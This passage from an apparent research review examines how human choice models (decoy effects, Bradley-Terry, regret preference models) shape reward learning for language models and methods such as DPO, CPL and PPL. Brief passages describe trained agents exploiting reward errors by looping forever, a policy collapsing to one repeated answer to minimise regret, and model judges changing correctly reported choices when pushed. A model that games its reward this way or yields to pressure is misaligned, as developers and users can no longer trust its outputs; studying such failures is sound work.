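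The most relevant of these studies for reward modeling used short written descriptions of restaurants. The original 1998 study found that adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the restaurant with good food from 38% to 61%. Frederick and colleagues repeated it with 199 people, describing one restaurant as having "superb taste" and "hearty portions" but inattentive waiters and dirty tablecloths. The shares were 47% without the decoy and 49% with it. In another experiment, they reproduced an earlier attraction effect when the descriptions combined numbers and words, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers.

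The restaurant replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original 23 points, but not against a smaller one. With about 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 15. An effect of 9 points, the average that Huber and colleagues found, is well within that interval.

Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) cite a 1999 study that found an attraction effect when people evaluated job candidates on video, without numerical data. They also cite a 2014 paper by Huber and colleagues to support the view that the effect replicates when researchers keep the main features of the original design. So the disagreement is partly about which conditions count as a fair test.

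### What this suggests for judging prose

Chatbot answers have no numerical ratings, so a rater has to work out from the text whether one is worse than another in every respect. With two 400-word answers, that is much harder than seeing that a rating of 40 is lower than 50. An ordinary third answer is therefore unlikely to be an effective decoy.

A near-copy with one glaring mistake could be an exception, because the shared text makes the difference easy to see. Language models sometimes produce an answer and a flawed near-copy of it when developers sample several answers to the same prompt.

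Asking raters to score each answer before choosing between them might also create an attraction effect, since the scores would supply the missing numbers. Frederick and colleagues tested this with televisions shown as photographs. When people rated the picture quality before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When they rated it afterwards, the decoy had no significant effect. But in a similar experiment with gambles, the decoy had no effect even when people estimated the probabilities first.

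These experiments tested only the attraction effect. Simonson's compromise experiments also used numbers, so they don't show whether people avoid extremes when reading prose. A compromise effect could plausibly appear with length, because a rater can see which of three answers is the longest without being given any scores.

### Menus with near-duplicates

The similarity effect requires only that people who like one answer also like others of the same kind, so it doesn't depend on numbers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that such preferences can make reward models favor answers that most people don't want.

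In their example, 60% of people like concise answers and 40% like verbose ones. Each menu contains two concise answers and one verbose answer. The people who like concise answers split evenly between the two, so each concise answer gets 30% of the choices and the verbose answer gets 40%. Under the multinomial logit, the most frequently chosen answer has the highest score, so the verbose answer scores higher than either concise one by log(40/30), or about 0.29.

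A policy that maximizes this score would always write verbose answers, pleasing 40% of people instead of 60%. If training also penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, and the starting model is equally likely to write either kind of answer, the trained policy would still be verbose about 95% of the time.

Asking raters to compare pairs avoids this problem. When they choose between one concise and one verbose answer, they pick the concise one 60% of the time, so it gets the higher score. But splitting the three-way choices into pairs afterwards doesn't help, because the verbose answer still beats each concise answer by 40 choices to 30.

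Xu and colleagues extend the argument with simulations of larger menus. In the example, if a menu has four concise answers and one verbose one, each concise answer gets 15% of the choices and the verbose one still gets 40%. The ratio of the verbose answer's share to that of each concise answer rises from 1.3 to 2.7. Showing raters more answers at once can therefore make the error worse, although it also seems to provide more information.

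Their simulations also cover an algorithm that tries to match choice probabilities instead of maximizing a reward. Matching keeps the policy from switching entirely to one kind of answer, but the result still depends on the menu. If a policy writes each answer in proportion to how often people choose it from these menus, each verbose answer is 4/3 as likely as each concise one. With equal numbers of concise and verbose answers, the policy would be verbose 57% of the time, although only 40% of people want verbose answers.

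The error depends on the mix of menus. If half of them contained two verbose answers and one concise one, the logit would correctly favor concise answers, by odds of about 1.6 to 1. The logit favors verbose answers only if more than 80% of the mixed menus (those with both kinds of answer) contain two concise answers. This could easily happen. If a language model writes each answer independently and is concise 90% of the time, 90% of the mixed menus will contain two concise answers. Training would then push the model away from the style most people prefer, partly because the model already used that style so often.

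This argument is supported by simulation, not by data from human raters. The later version, from February 2024, adds a reward-model test on a single prompt, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The example also assumes that people care only about style and pick at random between two answers of the same style. Real answers differ in other ways, so choices would rarely split so neatly. Still, the basic assumption that similar answers mostly take choices from each other is modest.

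None of these studies fits random regret minimization or another context-dependent model to people's choices among texts. They give reasons to expect particular effects, but they can't show whether such a model would predict raters' choices better than a flexible random utility model.

### Patterns that resemble context effects

In the example of concise and verbose answers, the pooled choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) only because people disagree, as in the mixed logit. A violation in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any rater judges answers by comparing them with the rest of the menu. Disagreement may be common. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which more than 30% of preference examples showed disagreement with systematic causes.

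Disagreement can't explain a true attraction effect, because a decoy can't raise the target's share among the same people if their rankings stay fixed.

Position effects can also be mistaken for decoy effects. Wu describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Suppose raters tend to choose the last answer on the screen, and the competitor comes last in the pair. If researchers then place a decoy after it, the competitor loses its advantage, and the target appears to have benefited from the decoy's content. Showing the answers in random order avoids this.

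A simple preference for longer answers doesn't violate IIA, because an answer gets the same length bonus on every menu. It can still confound an experiment if researchers make the decoy by deleting part of the target, because raters may be reacting to the decoy's length instead of the missing content. A preference for medium-length answers can also look like a compromise effect, but the medium answer would then win in pairwise comparisons too.

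A third answer can also provide information. A rater who doesn't know the maximum dose of a medicine may trust an answer more after seeing another that gives the same figure. The similar answer then helps the target by changing the rater's beliefs, while the rater's preferences may stay the same. Huber and colleagues raised the related possibility that people might take the presence of a decoy as a sign of which option was popular.

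Finally, the way developers fit the scores can create a reversal even if no rater's choices depend on the menu. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows this in a 2025 simulation with artificial preferences. RLHF favored response B, the majority's choice, when the data covered only B and R, but it gave almost all the probability to R when the data also included a third response, G.

The following rankings would produce such a reversal in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair:

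- 45% of raters rank the responses R, G, B
- 45% rank them B, R, G
- 10% rank them B, G, R

B beats R 55% of the time and beats G 55% of the time, but R beats G 90% of the time. R wins an average of 67.5% across its two pairings and B wins 55%, so Bradley-Terry gives R the higher score. Adding G to the dataset therefore reverses the order of B's and R's scores, although every rater has a fixed ranking and sees only pairs. In the *Jackpot!* simulation, a method with the same goal as Nash learning from human feedback favored B with or without G.

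### Decoys and language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, so context effects in models could also end up in the training data. The early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to choose between products described by price and quality, with and without a decoy. They compared base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and in some cases RLHF. They conclude that such training introduces or strengthens human-like biases, but their decoy results are mixed. A decoy for the more expensive product raised that product's share by 24 points in tuned Mistral and lowered it by 18 points in tuned T5. Only three of the eight decoy scores for tuned models in their main comparison are positive.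 Their results for two other biases, a preference for guaranteed gains and a tendency to accept believable arguments, support the conclusion much better.

Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent effect when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one example, the first nurse has three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the second has six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, has two and five, which is less of both than the first nurse but more patient care experience than the second.

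The decoy made both models more likely to choose the target for all six occupations, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. Even there, the effect appeared when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the bias. GPT-4 also tended to favor the most balanced candidate, as the compromise effect predicts.

With GPT-3.5, the attraction effect was also stronger when the decoy and the target had the same gender, an irrelevant similarity that the prompt conveyed only by writing "his" or "her".

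The candidates' order and letter labels also strongly biased the models, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six possible orders. In a study that used only one order, this bias could easily have looked like an effect of the decoy.

These experiments described the options to the models by years of experience, degrees, prices and quality ratings, so they resemble the original experiments on students more than a comparison of two essays. They show that a model can reproduce the attraction effect under the conditions in which people show it most reliably, but not that a model grading prose would do the same, or that current models still would.

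### Preferences that raters don't remember

Context effects are systematic changes in preference, but some of raters' stated preferences may be too weak for any choice rule to predict. Wu used choice blindness to test how firmly people hold their stated preferences. In this method, an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and then asks for a justification.

Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times each, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four.

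Some people defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, yet the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Other justifications matched the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered their reasons without noticing the swap.

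Participants made their choice before the swap, while they could see both answers. The next page showed only one answer and no letter to identify it, so participants had to remember the text to detect the swap. A person can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar answers and forget a minute later which one it was, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

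Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This may mean that their choices were unreliable, but people with stable preferences can also disagree with one another. The most direct test of reliability would be to show the same person the same pair again after a delay.

Language models had a different weakness. Without pressuring them, Wu told 15 model judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some seemed to rely on the written reasons still in their context. When DeepSeek-R1 had recorded its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also changed a correctly reported choice when openly pushed to, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models in that comparison.

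Unstable choices affect utility and regret models alike, because both treat unexplained variation as noise, but they can also hide a context effect. Suppose a decoy would raise the target's share from 50% to 62% among attentive raters, as in the earlier regret example, but 30% of choices are random. The target gets half of the random choices in a pair but only a third in a trio, so its overall share would rise from 50% to just 53%. Frederick and colleagues faced this problem in their large web survey, where many people chose the decoy. They estimated the number of random choices from the decoy's share and adjusted the results. A study of raters could do the same if the decoy were so poor that no attentive person would choose it.

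## What the learned reward means under each model

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt 4 and 3. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 1 is a difference in utility, measured in units of the raters' noise. If they follow some other rule, the same training code still produces the same scores, but the gap means something else.

### The closest fit to the comparisons

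*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) does not assume that Bradley-Terry is true. For every pair of answers, the data contain a probability that the first one wins. The paper proves that training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to these. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. These weights matter only when no set of scores matches every probability, in which case they determine which comparisons the fit gets wrong.

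The earlier three-way cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, shows how much the weights can matter. The three answers get equal scores only if every pair is equally common. If the data leave out the pair of C and A, the fit puts A above B and B above C, each by log 2, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually loses to C two times in three. Leaving out a different pair puts B or C on top instead, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

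A perfect fit doesn't prove that raters have utilities, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry always fits if the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. Developers sometimes create such data without asking anyone to compare answers, by labeling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers. The score then measures how much more often the strong model writes an answer than the weak model does. If the strong model writes it 6% of the time and the weak model 2%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

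The fit can also go wrong when raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly but the network can't represent their values. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 2, 3 and 1. The policy initially writes each a third of the time, and increasing its only parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, direct preference optimization (DPO) increases the parameter because raters prefer the first. The implied scores are 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. With a penalty weight λ of 1, the trained policy would write the best response 9% of the time, and the average value of its responses would fall from 2 to 1.85. A large language model is far more flexible, but it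 can't adjust the probability of every answer independently either.

Dong and colleagues argue that more flexibility has its own drawback. They split the avoidable training loss into a part from answers that the network can't distinguish and a part from preferences that no single score can reproduce. In the cycle, if a network can't distinguish A from C, B wins half its comparisons against them, and equal scores fit that perfectly. A richer network can distinguish all three, which exposes the cycle. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. However, a richer network can always reproduce a coarser one's scores, so the best loss it could reach is never higher. The increase at large sizes must therefore come from the training procedure or the limited data.

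### Average win rates when raters disagree

When raters have different tastes, a flexible Bradley-Terry model scores answers in order of their average probability of beating the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. The resulting order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. This happens because training stops adjusting an answer's score when the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the actual one (apart from a small correction if training also penalizes large scores). The predicted rate rises with the score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

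Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Most raters like A best, but B gets the highest score because raters choose it over C so often. The fitted model predicts that 46% of raters choose A over B, but 60% do.

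Developers usually sample the answers from a language model, so common answers appear in more comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) therefore weights each win by how often the model writes the opposing answer. In the example, A comes first if C makes up less than a quarter of the samples, and B comes first if C makes up more. A developer could reverse the ranking of A and B by changing how often the model writes C, even with the same raters and answers.

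Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that under identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that works with win rates directly, a suitable choice of sampling can put the best answer in any position except last. For any number of answers above two, there are majority preferences without cycles for which this happens. Sampling can't change the order if preferences get stronger along the ranking, so that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley-Terry guarantees this condition, but the example violates it, because A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats C 90% of the time.

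If developers collect new comparisons from each trained policy, the weights change with the policy. This would help in the example, since A is more likely to come first when the policy writes C less often. When preferences form a cycle, Chen and colleagues show that repeated DPO may never settle. By their formula, if all the samples come from the latest policy and the penalty always refers to the original model, repeated DPO keeps rotating on the two-in-three cycle once λ is below about 0.38.

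Near-duplicates can shift the weights too. Adding one paraphrase of A and one of B to the example reduces C from a third of the answers to a fifth, which puts A first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed a similar reversal with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions focused on romance got the highest average reward in the original data, but those focused on art came first after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and kept the rewards roughly the same in both datasets. The test used one prompt and no human raters, and the researchers don't claim to know how common such duplicates are in practice.

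Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by pairwise votes have the same weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that a developer can raise a model's rank by choosing which other models to enter. It tests a remedy that ranks models by how many others they beat, then gives the model in position r a weight of 1/r. In the example, C's share of the weight would fall from 33% to 18%, and A would come first.

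Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would get the top score.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) compares several other ways to summarize the same win rates, including rank centrality. This method is based on a hypothetical rater who keeps switching answers and is more likely to switch to one that often beats the current answer. In the example, this rater would spend 40% of the time on A, 35% on B and 25% on C, so A ranks first. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that a ranking of this kind agrees with the Borda count whenever Bradley-Terry holds and can contradict it otherwise. If Bradley-Terry does not hold, which answer the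 raters' choices rank as best can therefore depend on the summary the developer picks.

None of these rankings measures average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from training to mention it less. Suppose information about the grant has a utility of 10 for the poorest 20% of users and 0 for the others, while essay tips have a utility of 1 for the others and 0 for the poorest. The grant information has the higher average utility, 2 against 0.8, but the essay tips win 80% of comparisons.

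More data wouldn't solve this, because anonymous comparisons hide how strongly each rater feels. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover even the average rewards from them. If raters choose A 75% of the time, two equally common types of rater may both prefer it by 1.1 points, or one may be almost indifferent while the other prefers it by 100, for an average gap of 50. *Distortion of AI Alignment* does limit the damage under some conditions. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each rater follows Bradley-Terry, the best answer's average utility is at most

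[(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))]²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how sharply choices respond to utility. The limit is 1.17 when β is 1 and 6.4 when β is 5, so the guarantee is strongest when raters are noisy.

### When the score is an advantage

Knox and colleagues (2023) consider what happens if raters follow the regret preference model but developers assume the raters compare partial returns. The same training procedure fits both models, so it recovers the optimal advantage of each action, which the developers mistake for a reward.

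This mistake does no harm if the advantage is exact. The best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent can total at most zero, which it gets by always choosing a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. They also don't depend on the discount factor, because the best possible future is worth zero whatever the discount factor is.

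The advantage can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so an agent can tell from a single step whether it is moving toward the goal. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks and found that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

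Errors in the fitted advantage can do serious harm, however. One source is a constant added to every step, which comparisons of equally long segments leave undetermined. Suppose the constant is 1.5, so that a step toward the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns 1, and an agent that maximizes its total reward will do this forever instead of reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues call a path that returns to its starting state a loop. The agent will avoid ending the task if any loop has a positive total, and will end it even when it should continue if every loop has a negative total.

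An agent can avoid the problem by acting greedily, which means taking the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state and ignoring later steps. In the example, it compares 1.5 with −0.5 and moves toward the goal. Adding a constant to both numbers never changes its choice. Acting greedily also saves computation, since the agent doesn't need to plan.

To see how often the two methods differ, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on 90 small grid tasks, varying the number of comparisons, the length of the segments and the noise. Performance differed in 75 runs. The sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which method would do better in 73 of them, and in the other two both methods were near-optimal. Greedy choice didn't always do better, because a bias against ending a task helps when the task should go on forever.

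Adding comparisons that include the time after a task ends, with a reward of zero, moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to zero. Subtracting that highest value from all the values in its state makes it exactly zero, and the two methods then performed identically in all 90 tasks. Knox and colleagues don't recommend the subtraction, because it could change the best policy if raters judge by partial return. All the comparisons came from simulated raters who followed the regret preference model, so these experiments show the consequences of the mistake but don't test whether human raters cause it.

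### The missing future in chatbot training

Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next reply, without adding the scores of later replies. If the score is a reward, this is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero, which gives the rest of the conversation no value. Knox and colleagues find no justification for this in multi-turn conversations. If the score is an advantage, the practice makes sense, because the score already accounts for what later replies can achieve. In the earlier football example, asking which sport the user means has an advantage of 0 and guessing has an advantage of −0.4, so choosing the reply with the higher score leads to the better conversation, whatever the discount factor.

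*Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023), a short talk, explains why the interpretation could matter even though the code is the same. If raters compared sequences of several replies, a partial return model with a discount factor of zero would count only the first reply in each sequence, while the regret preference model would count them all.

This reading makes the standard method consistent, but it doesn't show that raters look ahead. Knox presents it as a hypothesis, and the main evidence for it comes from people judging a delivery van. If raters prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, the fitted score will favor guessing, whether developers call it a reward or an advantage.

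An advantage is also harder to reuse than a reward when circumstances change. Suppose half of users now leave when the chatbot asks them a question. Asking is then worth 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for guessing. A developer who knew the underlying rewards (1 for a correct answer, −0.1 for an extra turn) could work out that guessing is now better. The stored advantages would still be higher for asking, because they reflect how users behaved before the change.

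### An answer without a score of its own

Under Chorus's random regret minimization, an answer's attribute-level regret depends on the other answers it is compared with, but training a policy requires a score for each answer. A developer can get this score in at least three ways, each of which can misrepresent what raters want.

One option is to choose a fixed set of reference answers and score every new answer by its regret against them. The choice of references can then decide the ranking, so a developer who happens to pick thorough references would train a chatbot to give thorough answers. Suppose answer P scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, answer Q scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and both attributes have a weight of 1. Against a reference with 4 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, P's regret is 2.01 and Q's is 3.18, so P ranks higher. Against a reference with 1 for accuracy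 and 4 for brevity, the two regrets swap and Q ranks higher.

The score also depends on the quality of the references. Once an answer is three points more accurate than a reference, further improvement can lower its regret by at most 0.05, so weak references barely reward further improvement. If the references are far better than anything the policy writes, the regret curve is nearly straight and the score is almost a weighted sum. A developer could instead use the log-odds of beating a single reference, which is exactly a weighted sum because the regret model reduces to a linear logit on pairs. This avoids the dependence on reference quality but also removes everything that distinguishes the regret model.

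Another way is to compare each answer with samples from the current policy and average its regret. These references stay relevant as the policy improves, but the score no longer measures progress, because a better policy also produces better references. The training code must also treat the sampled answers as fixed. Otherwise, the policy can lower its average regret by changing both sides of the comparison, and the easiest way to do that is to write the same answer every time. Identical answers never outperform one another, so their average regret is as low as possible, even if the answer is terrible.

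The developer can also discard the menus, keep only the attribute weights, and score each answer by its weighted sum. This gives every answer a fixed score, but it drops the preference for answers that do reasonably well on everything, which may be why the developer chose the model. It can also change the scale of the scores. When the regret curve is nearly straight, the weights fitted to menus of three are about two-thirds as large as those of a linear logit fitted to the same choices. The trained policy would then move less from its starting point for the same λ.

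### What a route is worth

Transport economists face the same difficulty when they use people's choices to decide whether a new road is worth building. *Consumer surplus for random regret minimisation models* (Dekker and Chorus, 2018) examines this difficulty using 3,510 hypothetical route choices by 390 Dutch commuters. The regret model fit slightly better than the linear utility model, with a log-likelihood of −2,605 against −2,613.

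Under the utility model, saving an hour is worth about €23 on any route, but the regret model has no single figure. For one menu from the survey, the table shows how much more each route could cost, per hour saved, without changing its own regret, calculated from the fitted weights. The last two columns give Dekker and Chorus's estimates of what having each route available is worth to a commuter.

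| Route | Time | Cost | Value of an hour saved, regret | Value of the route, utility | Value of the route, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 minutes | €12.50 | €10 | €7.00 | €5.51 |
| B | 60 minutes | €9.00 | €25 | €1.49 | €1.63 |
| C | 75 minutes | €5.50 | €51 | €0.44 | €0.38 |

Route A is already the fastest, so speeding it up does little to reduce its regret, while raising its price puts it further behind on cost. The opposite is true of route C. If another menu offered a route faster than A, an hour saved on route A would be worth more, even though the commuter's tastes and route A itself were the same.

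To value a route, Dekker and Chorus imagine adding a toll and raising it until nobody chooses the route. The area under the curve of choice probability against toll is the consumer surplus, the amount by which the route's value to people exceeds what they pay. This method agrees with the standard economic measure for the utility model but is an approximation for the regret model, because giving people more money doesn't change the differences between routes and so doesn't change their regrets. Dekker and Chorus justify the method with the economist Kenneth McConnell's argument that a change in behavior probably reflects a change in welfare.

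The two models fit the data almost equally well, but their values for route A differed by more than 20%. The difference was even larger for improvements. Making route A five minutes faster was worth €1.43 under the utility model and €0.96 under the regret model.

The measure can value only one route at a time. Improving route A increases the regret of routes B and C, so the gain for A is an upper limit on the gain for the full set of routes. If a planner calculates the total value of several routes by removing them one by one, the result depends on the order of removal. Dekker and Chorus conclude that researchers must trade off behavioral realism against the ability to measure welfare.

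A developer could copy the method by measuring how many seconds an answer could be delayed before raters stopped choosing it. The result would be in a familiar unit, but it would still be the answer's value within that particular set of options.

### Whether to correct for decoys

Suppose raters split evenly between answers i and j, but choose i over j by 62% to 26% when a decoy is also on the menu, as in the earlier regret example. A developer who models this effect has to decide whether to keep it in the reward. Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't avoid the decision, because the fitted score will reflect whatever mixture of menus the dataset contains. The menu is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", since it influences the choices but isn't an input to the reward model.

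The best argument for treating the decoy effect as an error is that the user never sees the decoy. The chatbot will give the user one answer, and a discarded third answer can't make that answer more useful. Yet the decoy could have a large effect on training. A ratio of 62 to 26 is a score gap of 0.87, which, with a λ of 0.1, multiplies the odds of writing i instead of j by nearly 6,000. The even split and the lopsided one also can't both be right about which answer is better for the same user. If the developer accepts both as valid, whoever chooses the menus decides what the chatbot learns. On this view, the regret model is useful because it separates the influence of the menu from the attribute weights, and the developer keeps only the weights.

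The best argument against correcting for the menu is that a good reason for a choice can refer to the alternatives. In a standard example from economics, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but takes the medium slice when a large one is added. This violates regularity, but the guest hasn't made a mistake. A third answer can change a rater's judgment for an equally good reason. A medical answer that omits a side effect may seem acceptable until the rater sees another answer of the same length that includes it. The rater has learned that the omission was avoidable, and correcting for the menu would discard that information. The correction also requires treating some menu as neutral. Pairs are convenient, but nobody has shown that people express their real preferences when they see exactly two options. A developer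 who overrules raters' choices to recover their true preferences needs some evidence of what those preferences are.

Inconsistency alone can't supply that evidence, because the polite guest's choices would look inconsistent to anyone who ignored the menu. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a measure of annotators' inconsistency to diagnose whether their preferences are valid, and finds that inconsistency varies between domains. Such a measure can identify choices worth re-examining.

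If the third answer taught the rater something about the other two, that lesson still holds when the user sees only one answer, so the developer should keep the third answer's effect on the learned reward. If it only made one of the others look good by comparison, the benefit disappears when the user sees a single answer, and the developer has reason to remove the effect. That reason doesn't apply to a product that shows users several drafts to choose from, because the comparison is then part of what they experience.

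Developers could find out which case they have by showing raters both of their conflicting choices, with the full menus, and asking which one they stand by and why. The menus would have to stay on the screen, because Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests that an explanation given from memory would be weak evidence of what a rater prefers.

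## Whether other choice models produce better-trained systems

Several methods based on other models of choice have beaten direct preference optimization (DPO) on benchmarks, some by wide margins. But software produced almost all the labels in these tests, and the methods also differ from DPO in the shape of the loss, the tuning and the weight they give to different parts of an answer. The gains therefore don't show that a better account of human choice produces a better-trained system.

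### Replacing the advantage with the policy

Knox and colleagues' algorithm for the regret preference model has to estimate the best behavior again whenever the reward changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions. With the bonus, the optimal policy π* takes each action with a probability that depends only on its optimal advantage A*:

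π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a)/λ)

where λ is the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives A* = λ log π*. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore puts λ log π in place of the advantage, where π is the policy in training:

loss = −log σ(λ Σ log π(a⁺|s⁺) − λ Σ log π(a⁻|s⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments, and the sums run over the steps in each segment, without discounting. Suppose λ is 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the model predicts that people choose the preferred segment 80% of the time.

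This method needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning stage. It also removes the unknown constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The data can still fit several policies equally well. If people compare only two of three actions and prefer each equally often, a policy that takes each of those two half the time fits no better than one that takes each 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time. Hejna and colleagues discourage the second policy by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a factor below 1, which favors policies that keep both segments likely.

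When people compare two complete answers to one prompt, the regret model reduces to the standard model. CPL's derivation then gives DPO if it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. CPL therefore offers nothing new on ordinary single-turn chatbot data.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using labels they calculated from regret. With one comparison per pair of segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward under the partial return model and then trains a policy on it. When the labels are based on regret, that reward is an estimate of the advantage, so the test compared two ways of using the same quantity rather than two choice models.

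They also used 100 or 500 real human comparisons on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three of the four, but higher than another method, Preference Transformer, on only one. CPL did worst on a dataset for which, they report, one person chose clips by rules planned in advance.

### Regret for an imperfect agent

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL treats every segment as if an optimal agent had produced it. Their method, PPL, measures regret as

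V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

where μ is the policy that produced the segment, and Q^μ is the total reward that policy can expect after taking action a. Suppose a driver takes the right road, from which a perfect driver would earn 10, but this driver usually misses a later turn and earns 6. Taking the road has a regret of 0 in the sense of Knox and colleagues and 4 in this one.

With the same bonus for varied actions, Cho and colleagues prove that

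−regret = λ [log π*(a|s) − D(μ, π*)]

where D is the total divergence between μ and the optimal policy that one can expect after the action. PPL puts the policy in training in place of π*, adds up this score over each segment, and compares the totals with the logistic function. The log-probability term makes preferred actions more likely, as in CPL. The divergence term also pulls the policy toward whatever the producer of the preferred segment tends to do next, and pushes it away from what the producer of the rejected segment tends to do next.

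Calculating D exactly would require running μ forward from every step. PPL instead uses the next few steps of the recorded segment as a single sample. If the number of those steps is set to zero, PPL becomes CPL.

Cho and colleagues used the same six robot tasks. Some datasets came from policies that succeed about half the time, and others also included data from policies that succeed 20% of the time. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

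| Data | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs compared | 58% | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| Similar policies, one comparison per segment | 55% | 51% | 69% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, all pairs compared | 43% | 34% | 52% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, one comparison per segment | 44% | 40% | 58% | 66% |

PPL had the best average on every dataset, while CPL did worse than imitating the preferred segments. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier than those in the original CPL tests. They calculated the labels using value estimates from a policy that always succeeds, so the labels seem to measure regret against optimal behavior, as CPL assumes. If so, CPL did worst despite modeling the labeler correctly, and PPL's advantage came from something other than a more accurate choice model.

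Knowing the policy that produced the data helped. When Cho and colleagues withheld it and assumed each segment came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions, performance fell slightly on data from similar policies and substantially on mixed data.

### Regret-based training of language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to chatbots as Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). The score of an answer is

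λ Σ_t [log(π(o_t)/π_ref(o_t)) − D_t]

where o_t is the answer's t-th token, π_ref is the starting model, and each probability depends on the text so far. The log-ratio measures how much more likely training has made the token. D_t is the expected future divergence between the model that wrote the answer and the model in training. The loss is −log σ of the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's.

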